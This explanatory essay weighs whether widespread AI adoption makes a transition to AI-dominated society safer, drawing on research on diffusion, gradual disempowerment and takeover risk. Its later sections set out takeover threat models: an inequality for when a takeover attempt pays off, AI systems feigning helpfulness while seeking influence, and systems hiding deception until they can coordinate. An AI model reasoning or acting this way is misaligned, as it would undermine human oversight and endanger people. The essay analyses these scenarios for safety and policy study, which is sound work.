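# Does widespread beneficial AI make a gradual transition to an AI-dominated society safer?

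## What the question asks

Artificial intelligence has spread from laboratories into clinics, offices, government departments and private life, mostly because people found it useful. Researchers in AI safety and AI policy disagree about whether this spread makes a later transition to a society run largely by AI safer. Some expect it to make the transition gradual, leaving time to notice and undo mistakes. Others expect the same useful systems to take over decisions from people one by one, or to occupy positions from which they could suddenly seize power.

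An imagined town illustrates the disagreement. Its clinics buy a triage system, and waiting times fall. Its benefits office buys a claims-assessment system, and payments arrive in days instead of weeks. Its largest employer automates only after a competitor does so and undercuts it, much like the hammer manufacturer in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. Ten years later, a doctor still signs each treatment plan, a caseworker still signs each award, and residents still elect a council, which votes every spring on budget options that an AI system has drafted. This raises the question of what the residents still decide.

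In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, published in Homeland Security News Wire, RAND policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes three ways human agency can shrink. Automation can remove people from a decision, AI systems can effectively join the group that decides, or AI systems can shape the options people choose from. He calls the last agenda control and thinks it is the subtlest, because people never see the excluded options. The council's budget vote is an example. Boudreaux argues that even if each delegation makes perfect sense, thousands or millions of them may leave no person really deciding anything.

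The town may not have reached that point. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment, since people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. If the benefits office still employs people who can assess a claim by hand, and the council can cancel the contract without stopping the payments, the town has delegated a great deal but can take it back. If neither is true, the town has little control left beyond the signatures.

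### The terms

Diffusion is the spread of AI into use by people, firms and governments, as distinct from growth in what AI can do. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate invention (new methods, such as large language models), innovation (products that use those methods), adoption (the decision of one person or firm to use a product) and diffusion (the wider social process through which adoption rises).

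Beneficial deployment means using AI in ways that make its users better off, with each use judged separately. Every system in the town could meet that standard, and the residents could still dislike the systems' combined effect.

An AI-dominated society is one where AI systems do most of the work and make most of the important decisions, whether or not people live well in it. Bales uses "domination" in a stronger sense in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, reserving the word for illegitimate power over people.

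Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or withdraw the AI systems that shape their future. Definitions vary. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, speaks of systems that "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control", in the wording that *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed existing definitions for *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), found no consensus that policymakers could act on, and proposed three degrees instead:

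- Deviation covers events that cause some harm and are fairly easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control covers events that cause great damage and are difficult, though possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control covers events that are maximally severe and permanent.

The town fits awkwardly on this scale because it may never suffer a harmful event. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes passive from active loss of control, which suits the town better. In passive loss, people delegate important decisions to AI systems because competition pushes them to or because they trust the systems. In active loss, AI systems bypass or oppose human oversight.

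Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and writers call it slow or fast depending on how long it lasts. In a sudden takeover, one or more AI systems quickly seize decisive power against human wishes. A fast takeoff need not lead to a takeover, which could also follow a slow takeoff.

### Three speeds

Arguments on both sides often run together how fast capability grows, how fast use spreads, and how fast people lose control.

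Use of AI can lag far behind its capability. About a year after companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of free ChatGPT users and fewer than 7 per cent of paying users were using them on a given day. These figures came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and were relayed by the technology publisher O'Reilly. Narayanan and Kapoor find this kind of lag reassuring. They argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that AI's economic effects will be slow because organisations change slowly, and that this would hold however much progress in AI methods sped up. But the lag can also be seen as a capability overhang, which is ability that AI systems already have but people don't yet use, and which could therefore take effect all at once. Which reading is right depends on whether the obstacles to use disappear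 gradually or all at once.

The speed at which control goes is a further matter. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which borrows its method from safety engineering, treats that speed as a dimension of its own: control could vanish in an instant or over years. Sienicki and Sienicki express the relation as a gap between two quantities,

G(t) = C(t) − K(t),

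where C(t) stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t and K(t) for the combined capacity of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt them. The gap widens whenever C grows faster than K. Neither quantity has an agreed measure, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn that a widening gap does not by itself prove control inadequate, since the safeguards may have had margin to spare. The notation is still useful for locating diffusion in the argument, because diffusion plausibly moves both terms. Wider use connects AI to more decisions that matter, which raises C. It also gives users and regulators experience, which may raise K. The optimistic thesis amounts to a bet that the second effect keeps up with the first.

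People can also lose control while they still hold every job. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous systems. It concludes that if such teams outcompete other workers because they are more efficient, but their output drifts from what people working alone would have valued, important work may stop reflecting human values even with a person nominally in the loop throughout.

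### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024) draws the clearest contrast between sudden and gradual disaster in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. Under what she calls the decisive hypothesis, AI causes catastrophe through abrupt, large-scale events that wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A well-known example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which kills people because they might switch it off or because their bodies are usable material.

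Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and interact, weakening society's resilience (its capacity to absorb harm and recover) until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, AI-made propaganda has polluted public debate, attackers use insecure household devices against power grids, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. She compares the process to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but add up. This path differs from the decisive one in cause as well as speed, because it requires only the interaction of many lesser systems rather than one extremely powerful system.

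Her accumulative catastrophe still ends suddenly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that need not end that way. As AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state, humans gradually lose influence over all three, without anyone seizing power. Since "gradual" covers both accounts, it helps to ask separately how widely society used AI before humans lost control and how quickly they lost it.

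| | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow use beforehand** | A system still inside its developer's laboratory far outstrips people and seizes power before most of society has used it | A few ministries or one army hand decisions to AI, office by office, while the public hardly touches it |
| **Wide use beforehand** | AI systems already at work in banks, armies and factories act together against their owners, or a shock brings down institutions that years of AI use have weakened | AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state until their influence is gone, with no seizure of power |

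Wide use of AI can precede either kind of loss, so evidence that AI is spreading slowly and usefully does not show which column the world is in. The 2010 Flash Crash, which followed a years-long shift to automated trading, shows how the lower left cell could come about. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes how one large order set off selling by high-frequency trading algorithms. Leading US stock indices fell and rebounded within half an hour, temporarily erasing almost $1 trillion in market value.

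Chin's precedent for sudden loss of control, the Chilean coup of 1973, arguably belongs in the same row, because the state already relied on the army that overthrew President Salvador Allende.

Narayanan and Kapoor also cite the Flash Crash, but draw the opposite lesson. The crash led to new curbs on trading, such as circuit breakers, which halt a market automatically. Regulators could impose those curbs because they still had authority over the exchanges, and a real loss of control would remove that authority.

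### Four claims in one thesis

The view that widespread beneficial AI makes the transition safer contains four separate claims.

1. Diffusion slows the pace of change.
2. Diffusion makes a sudden takeover less likely.
3. Diffusion keeps people able to correct course.
4. The AI-dominated society to which diffusion leads is acceptable.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. For example, slow diffusion could give people more time without removing the danger. If diffusion took thirty years, AI systems could still end up outnumbering people, outperforming them in many domains, and embedded in military and economic systems. Bales notes that AI systems in that position might be able to seize further power if they could coordinate.

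Even without a takeover, people could lose the means to correct course if firms and states stop needing them. Kulveit and colleagues attribute much of the good behaviour of institutions to their dependence on people's work, taxes and cooperation. Institutions' tendency to serve people they depend on is called implicit alignment.

A town that is fully able to cancel its contracts might still keep renewing them until it has a way of life that most residents regret, in which there is little useful work and a few people hold the gains.

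The last claim doesn't depend on the third either. In *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture published by Hyperdimensional, an OpenAI employee speaking for himself imagines companies that run better once their human managers and owners stop directing them. He allows that people might benefit tremendously from an economy they no longer steer, if the machines held them in high regard. Whether that would be acceptable depends on which kind of disempowerment one objects to. Bales distinguishes incapacitation, in which people lose the power to build a flourishing life, from disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the shape of civilisation. Kulveit and colleagues draw a similar distinction within the economy. Under relative disempowerment, people stay well off while their share of influence shrinks, and under absolute disempowerment, they struggle to secure even basic needs. Someone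 who cares only about incapacitation and absolute disempowerment can accept a future in which people flourish without influence, but someone who cares about disenfranchisement must reject it.

### Origins and present positions

The fear of machines taking over goes back at least to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863. Kasirzadeh traces it through the mathematicians Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good to Bostrom, who from 2002 drew systematic attention to superintelligence as a threat to human survival. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made an influential case that takeoff would be slow. A year later he described how people might lose control without a coup. Kulveit and colleagues cite him when they argue that AI labour may be too fast and too large in scale for people to oversee. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis followed in 2024 and *Gradual Disempowerment* in January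 2025.

Experts remain far apart. ASIS International, a security industry body, notes in its summary of the 2026 International AI Safety Report that some consider loss of control implausible while others think it likely enough to take seriously. The main positions are these:

- Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to unfold over decades with people in control, and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides published by the World Bank, advises policymakers to improve resilience and promote diffusion.
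- Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Prospect sets against them, warns that current AI systems already deceive their users, and his 2025 scenario with several co-authors is a standard account of rapid takeover.
- Kulveit told CBS News that people who are simply competing with machines will probably lose.
- The *Silent Consensus* lecturer thinks that many in the technology industry tacitly expect human primacy to end, and he does not regard this as a positive vision.
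- Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, considers the gradual scenarios unlikely as written, because they leave out organised resistance and social conflict.
- Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, and finds that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require extremely strong forms of AI power.
- Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, expects trade, law and property rights to protect people in an economy that AI systems largely run.

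## How slowly useful AI spreads, and where it spreads fast

Narayanan and Kapoor give the fullest defence of the claim that diffusion slows the pace of change in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades because invention, product development, adoption and organisational change each have their own speed limit.

### Four speed limits

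Narayanan and Kapoor think invention is slower than the volume of research suggests. AI researchers tend to work on the same popular ideas, and they neglected neural networks for decades. Publishing papers faster may even make it harder for a new idea to displace an old one.

Products take even longer to develop when mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars also improved their systems through repeated trials, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how far they could expand each round of driving on real roads. Developers may also have to repeat the learning in each sector, and sometimes in each organisation, because much of what a firm knows is unwritten.

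Adoption depends on habits. In August 2024, 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI, but that use amounted to only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. People adopt AI more slowly where decisions have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of machine learning for decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also cite a sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic, which looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on doctors already suspecting sepsis, because one of its inputs was whether they had prescribed antibiotics for it.

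Their model for organisational change is electrification. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power had barely affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

*Lab vs. Life*, an analysis by Second Thoughts, reduces the essay's argument to a prediction and a choice. The prediction is that AI will not quickly become general and capable enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies. The choice is that people will resist the temptation to remove humans from the loop. If this is right, the slowness comes partly from caution, which competitors could abandon much faster than they could rebuild a factory.

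### The AI Futures Project's rebuttal

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Kokotajlo's takeover scenario, disputes six of the essay's theses in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

The group argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious adopters, but that the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. A doctor can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT without the meetings, contracts and training that a hospital needs when it buys a prediction tool. The group cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It also argues that AI laboratories, governments and armed forces matter far more than other adopters. Laboratories face little regulation and know how to use their own models, so few of the usual obstacles apply to them.

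The AI Futures Project attributes the supposed speed limits on learning to data efficiency, meaning how much a system learns from a given amount of experience. Teenagers learn to drive in months. If self-driving systems needed two decades, in its view that is because they learn inefficiently, and later systems may learn better. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation of AI research to increase gradually, without a single moment at which self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees that growth will be continuous, but points out that continuous growth can still be extremely fast.

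The two sides also disagree about how far AI can surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance limits accuracy and good human forecasters are already close to that limit. The AI Futures Project replies that better methods have repeatedly beaten the best forecasters of their day, and sees no reason to think the limit is near the present human level.

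The group's other objections concern safety. It says auditing and monitoring may work while AI is near human level, but would fail against much more capable AI unless it also had acceptable goals. It objects to setting catastrophic misalignment aside as speculative, noting that in early 2020 many people treated uncertainty about COVID-19 as a reason for calm. It also argues that even if transformative AI is 25 or more years away, climate change and antibiotic resistance show the harm of preparing late.

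Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished deployment from diffusion in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new capability overnight, but its effects depend on who uses it, for how long and for what. They noted that most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before.

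They also denied that much depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. They argued that the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the systems, so better technical design cannot remove them. But they granted in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI developers achieve recursive self-improvement. This is a large concession, because the AI Futures Project bases most of its case on that possibility.

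In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) considered whether AI is normal. He accepted that it would affect jobs slowly but was much more worried about its risks. Kapoor and Narayanan replied for the Knight First Amendment Institute that their labour-market argument rests on slow diffusion, while their argument about misuse rests on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability. They acknowledged that an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. Slow diffusion therefore does not give someone defending a hospital's computers as much time as it gives workers and employers.

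### What adoption surveys count

Surveys of AI use produce very different figures, largely because they ask different questions. The US Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks, used to ask whether they used AI "in producing goods or services" but now asks about use "in any business function" (Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). Poleg, in *Firms using AI*, dates the change to 17 November 2025 and warns against reading the resulting jump in reported use as growth in adoption.

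Adoption seemed to stall shortly before the survey question changed. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* used the old question to estimate that the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work had slipped to 11 per cent. Later figures, based on the new wording, do not show a lasting stall. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's chart of Census data, put the share of US firms using AI at 17.3 per cent for 3 to 16 November 2025. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran, 2026), a Minneapolis Fed article, put it at 22 per cent at the end of July 2026 and reported that firms' plans implied a rise of another 3 points within six months. The share reached 24.6 per cent in the survey ending on 4 October, so most of the expected rise came in about two months, although a single survey can overstate a trend.

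Other surveys find much more AI use. The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) covers firms in its region. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) compares the Census with an index from the payments company Ramp and a survey by the consultancy McKinsey.

| Survey | Period | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census data, from Kent Applied | 21 September to 4 October 2026 | A US firm used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
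| New York Fed | August 2026 | A firm in New York or northern New Jersey used AI in the past six months for more than looking up information | 61% of service firms, 51% of manufacturers |
| Ramp, from Benaich | September 2026 | A US business in Ramp's sample paid for an AI product that month | 55.9% |
| McKinsey, from Benaich | May to June 2026 | A respondent said that their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

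The Census figure is the best guide to the typical US firm, because the Ramp and McKinsey samples over-represent digitally minded or large companies. But most workers do not work for the typical firm. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of Census data from November 2025 to January 2026, found that the 18 per cent of firms using AI accounted for 32 per cent of employment.

None of these shares measures how much firms rely on AI. In his World Bank slides, Narayanan uses a different measure for each stage: benchmarks for invention, trials with professionals for products, surveys for early adoption and economic indicators for adaptation. Evidence closer to that last stage mostly supports his and Kapoor's view. In the New York Fed's survey, only 17 per cent of workers used AI at the median AI-using service firm, and 7 per cent at the median AI-using manufacturer. Of the adopters in *The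 Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57 per cent used AI in three or fewer business functions.

Effects on output are smaller still. In a survey of about 6,000 firms in four countries, summarised in @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), 69 per cent used AI, but 89 per cent reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

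The same gap appears in software, where AI has advanced furthest. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found, in work MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Writing code is one step in making a product, so when it speeds up, the other steps limit how quickly the product is released.

Personal use has spread more widely than use by firms. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* estimates that 62 per cent of Americans were using generative AI in May 2026, though only about a quarter of users reported using it every day.

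The AI Futures Project bases its case on aggressive adopters, which averages can hide. In Ramp's data for October 2026, as reported by Inc. Russia, the median company spent about $16 per employee a month on AI. Among the 1 per cent that spent most, the median was about $10,200. Ramp's chief economist estimated that roughly 1 per cent of the companies in the sample supplied 80 per cent of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic earned from that sample. Both camps can therefore find support in the same economy, because most firms are experimenting with AI while a few are rebuilding their work around it.

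### Inside the laboratories

AI developers are among the fastest adopters. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before the preview of its coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic also reported that code output per person had risen eightfold. In September 2026 it said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work, up from under 1 per cent in February, though people still supervised that work. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that OpenAI described a similar change among its own researchers, who had come to use coding agents in their daily work.

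Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) forecast that automation would expand each leading laboratory's effective workforce from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two.

Readers have good reasons to discount the laboratories' figures. The figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of its research Claude led. Lines of code are also a poor measure of research, as the gap between coding activity and releases suggests. A laboratory may write eight times as much code and still have to wait for computing power, experimental results or good ideas.

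Outside measurements have so far shown no sustained doubling in the pace of research. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many tests into one index of AI capability. In September 2026 it estimated that the leading score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no lasting acceleration while Anthropic handed most of its coding to Claude. The index measures the pace of research only indirectly, since progress could hold steady if researchers worked faster but their problems got harder. Still, a large and lasting speed-up should eventually appear in it.

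Even without a doubling, fast use of AI in laboratories weakens the claim that diffusion slows the pace of change. Laboratory use raises C, the capabilities of AI. Slow public use holds down K, society's capacity to manage AI, because courts, employers and regulators learn from public use where AI fails. If only laboratories adopt AI quickly, society gets more capable systems with little extra experience of managing them.

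Narayanan and Kapoor would object that what a system can do in a laboratory has few consequences until somebody deploys it. This objection is strong where the expected effects depend on ordinary firms, which have to reorganise before much changes. It is weaker for the laboratories, ministries and armed forces that the AI Futures Project has in mind, where a few deployments could matter a great deal. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. National adoption figures therefore support their forecast for the economy more firmly than a general claim that society will have decades to adjust.

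### What can change during a two-year law

Estimates of how quickly AI's abilities grow often use task length. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gives them tasks that take skilled people a known amount of time, and finds the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. From 2019 to 2025, that length doubled about every seven months. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the more recent doubling time was about four months, using a stricter threshold of 80 per cent success.

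Suppose a legislature takes two years to draft, debate and pass a law on AI. If task length doubles every d months, it grows over those 24 months by a factor of

2^(24/d).

Task length grows 64-fold (six doublings) with d = 4 and about 11-fold with d = 7. If a bill is drafted when AI can complete one day's work, then by the time it takes effect AI could complete about 64 working days' work (about three months) in the faster case and about 11 days' work in the slower one. Either change could make the bill's assumptions obsolete.

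Adoption grew much less over a similar period. The Census share rose by about two-fifths in the eleven months to early October 2026. With a doubling time of four months, task length would have grown more than sixfold in those eleven months.

Task length leaves out much of what determines AI's effects. A system that succeeds half the time may be acceptable for drafting a program but not for paying benefits. Task length measures how long a task takes a person, not how long the AI system spends on it or can safely run without supervision. It also does not show how many organisations use a system or what authority they give it. Test designers need tasks they can score, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the easier a task is to score, the less it resembles the parts of professional work that depend on judgement. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks,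 so the 64-day figure extends the trend far beyond the tested range.

### Does holding back use store up a jump?

According to the capability overhang argument, slow use of AI is itself dangerous. Suppose AI could already do most of a clerk's job, but offices used it only to draft emails. Each new model would widen the gap between what offices did with AI and what they could do with it. If the obstacles to wider use then suddenly disappeared, many offices would change at once, and regulators would face several years of change in a few months. On this view, steady use is safer because people gain experience with each level of ability before the next arrives.

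Few people used ChatGPT's reasoning models before OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches users to a reasoning model automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor report in their newsletter that use then rose dramatically. One product decision had removed an obstacle for millions of people, but their jobs, managers and procedures stayed the same, and those change one office at a time.

The reasons firms give for not using AI also suggest that any overhang would be released in stages. About half of the non-adopters in the New York Fed's survey said their work was not suited to AI. More than a third worried about privacy or security, roughly a third lacked staff with the right skills, and about a quarter thought AI was not yet good enough. Cost was among the least common reasons. Firms that find AI inadequate might quickly adopt a better model, but firms that lack skilled staff would still need to train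 people.

Developers can also deliberately create an overhang of unused ability by limiting who may use a model. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations on 3 September 2026 and said that paying ChatGPT users would get it within days. Willison (2026) had used it by 2 November to redraw a chart of Census data on AI adoption in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. A delay of days or weeks leaves little time for an overhang to build up. Adoption figures up to early October show no sudden change, but they are too early to show one because firms take months to put a new model to use.

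OpenAI has kept Astra's advanced hacking abilities restricted for longer. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers has full access. The overhang argument is more troubling for hacking because attackers need no staff training or new procedures. In their 2026 reply, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available AI trails the most advanced models by a few months at most. They warn that if governments rely mainly on restricting access, a single breakthrough that makes models cheaper to train could cause instability, which would do more damage because society had not prepared.

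Yet Kapoor and Narayanan accept that delaying a release can help if defenders use the time, for example to repair weaknesses in hospitals, schools and power grids. The releases of 2026 are too recent to show whether defenders have done enough. The overhang argument also tends to leave out that a developer can keep using a restricted model in its own research. The restriction then slows the public in gaining experience with AI without necessarily slowing work on the model's successor.

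## Whether wide use makes a sudden takeover harder or easier

Wide use of AI might protect people from a sudden takeover even if it gained them no extra time. An AI system that tried to seize power would face banks, hospitals and armies that use AI to defend themselves, as well as many other AI systems with different owners, none far ahead of the rest. But wide use would also give AI systems access to those institutions' accounts, records and weapons.

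### Resilience or restriction

Kapoor and Narayanan defend the protective view in their 2026 reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They favor resilience over nonproliferation, which means restricting dangerous AI to a few actors.

Nonproliferation worked to some extent for nuclear weapons because they require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck, since the main techniques are well known. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore expect a government that is serious about nonproliferation to need ever tougher measures, first against open-weight models, which anyone can download, and then against ordinary paid access. They would rather block attacks at later stages. Against biological attacks, for instance, they propose screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

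Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is software security. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found flaws in code on a scale no human expert could match. Defenders made good use of these tools, partly because they had fuller access to the systems they were testing. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that attackers briefly had the advantage on the early internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They don't expect the AI transition to be smooth by default, and they doubt that the US government is good at the legislation, funding and coordination that resilience requires.

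Their argument is mainly about people who misuse AI. A tool that searches code for flaws has no aims of its own, so the precedent is a poor guide to what happens when defenders cannot trust their own AI systems.

### When takeover is not easy

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has analysed when an AI system would have reason to attempt a takeover. The system would have to be able to make and carry out complex plans. It would also have to care about outcomes in the world, over a long enough period for a takeover to help bring them about. A system that cares only about delivering coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes a month. Finally, the attempt would have to look better to the system than its best peaceful alternative.

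A simple inequality captures this last condition. Suppose the system values a successful takeover at S, a failed attempt at F and its best peaceful option at B, where S is the highest and F the lowest. If it expects an attempt to succeed with probability p, it should try only when

pS + (1 − p)F > B, which means p > (B − F)/(S − F).

With S = 100, B = 60 and F = 0, the system needs a chance of success above 60 per cent for a takeover attempt to be worthwhile. If its peaceful option improves, raising B to 95, it needs a chance above 95 per cent. But if success is practically certain, how bad failure would be hardly matters, and even a slight preference for ruling the world is enough. Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI catastrophe relies heavily on this situation, in which AI could take over very easily and in many different ways.

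The number of routes to power matters too. Suppose developers have imperfectly trained a system not to lie or harm people. If it has a thousand routes to power, it can probably find one that its inhibitions do not cover, but it might find none if it could succeed only by deceiving staff or breaking into data centres.

Wide defensive use of AI could therefore reduce a system's incentive to attempt a takeover by closing routes and lowering p. This reasoning assumes that the system judges its chances fairly well, since an overconfident system might attack anyway. It also assumes that the system acts alone. Carlsmith is more optimistic about preventing one AI system from gaining overwhelming power than about preventing several systems with different values from gaining it together.

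### The software flaws of October 2026

Security teams tested AI-assisted defence on a large scale in 2026. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a project in which the security company and OpenAI looked for flaws in widely used open-source software. In the first week they found hundreds, and they submitted 64 proposed changes and 51 reports to 19 software projects. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that, two days before a hacking contest, Mozilla fixed a flaw in its Firefox browser that researchers had found with GPT-5.5. Five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox then withdrew.

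PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites, provided a much harder test in October. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that an audit in 2024 had found one of two serious flaws. Nobody then knew how to use it to take control of a server, and PHP's developers could not agree on a repair. In August 2026 an outside review by AI companies raised the alarm. Sundararajan reports in *Black October* that two groups found the flaws, one using OpenAI's models and the other using in-house models at Wiz, a security company owned by Google.

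Details leaked before the repair was ready, and governments took some of their websites offline as a precaution. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the first known attempt to exploit the flaws came four days before PHP's developers released the repair. Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* points out that any published repair shows attackers where the flaw was, and that AI helps them exploit it before everyone has installed the repair.

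Yet the damage was limited. About three weeks after the fix, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* described millions of attempted attacks but only a few confirmed break-ins. Whittaker (2026) judged in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacking.

Many servers survived without any repair, so resilience does not fully explain this outcome. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reported that 32.5 million PHP services were still running vulnerable versions nearly a week after disclosure. Only about a quarter of the services that revealed their version had a repaired one, though the true share was probably higher because some suppliers repair software without changing its version number. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* found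 that nearly 73 per cent of installations were running versions that PHP's developers no longer supported, and that the foundation behind PHP had one full-time employee.

The attack was also hard to reuse. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* explains that an attack built for one server rarely works on the next, because a server's memory layout depends on its PHP version, its extensions and the application it runs. @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026) reports that attackers in one campaign had a list of about 19,000 devices but selected only 240 as targets. So small differences between servers protected many unpatched ones.

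AI may weaken that protection. In tests by Hacktron, itself a security company, the most advanced models adapted the attack to a new server within hours, while the open models it tried failed. Restrictions on the most advanced models therefore probably helped, though Hacktron expects the gap to narrow. Defenders also had a head start because OpenAI reserves its specialised hacking model for vetted security teams, so the events of October tested early access for defenders as much as wide use.

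The longer trend is still unclear. The Indian Express' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say* reports research by the security firm VulnCheck, which found that AI had helped to double the number of software flaws discovered in a year. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, expects a couple of years of constant alarms, followed by a safer internet. In late November, Arghire's *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (2026) described another PHP flaw that reopened the same line of attack. The lecturer published by Hyperdimensional expects other capabilities with good and bad uses to follow, each starting its own race between defenders and attackers.

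These episodes tested defences against outside hackers, not what would happen if the defenders' own AI systems turned against them.

### Systems already in place

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two ways AI could go wrong, the second of which ends in a sudden breakdown. Developers train AI systems by keeping whatever performs well, and some of the resulting systems may seek to expand their own influence. While people are in charge, such a system has good reason to be helpful, because people give more responsibility to systems that serve them well. People therefore cannot tell from good service whether a system seeks influence or simply does its job.

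As people hand over more work to automated systems, society eventually reaches a point where it could not recover if many of them failed together. Then a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack pushes a few systems into conditions their training did not cover. They fail, which makes the disturbance worse and causes other systems to fail. This does not require the systems to have agreed on a plan, because it is enough that many of them stop serving people during the same crisis.

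Wide use could also make such a breakdown harder to see coming. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said that AI systems would be numerous and fast, and would have seen far more data about their own fields than any person. People who deploy an AI system today often have to understand the job quite well, but he expected that AI could take over the work of deployment too.

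In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky imagines a company that trains its AI systems to stop deceiving people and stealing money. Recorded incidents become rarer with each new model, and the company prepares to sell a bigger one to its military and financial customers. The systems may have become honest, or they may have become better at avoiding detection and be waiting until they can team up. Years of good behaviour under human control cannot establish how they would behave without it. Karnofsky compares the company to King Lear, who had to judge how his daughters would treat him once they had power over him.

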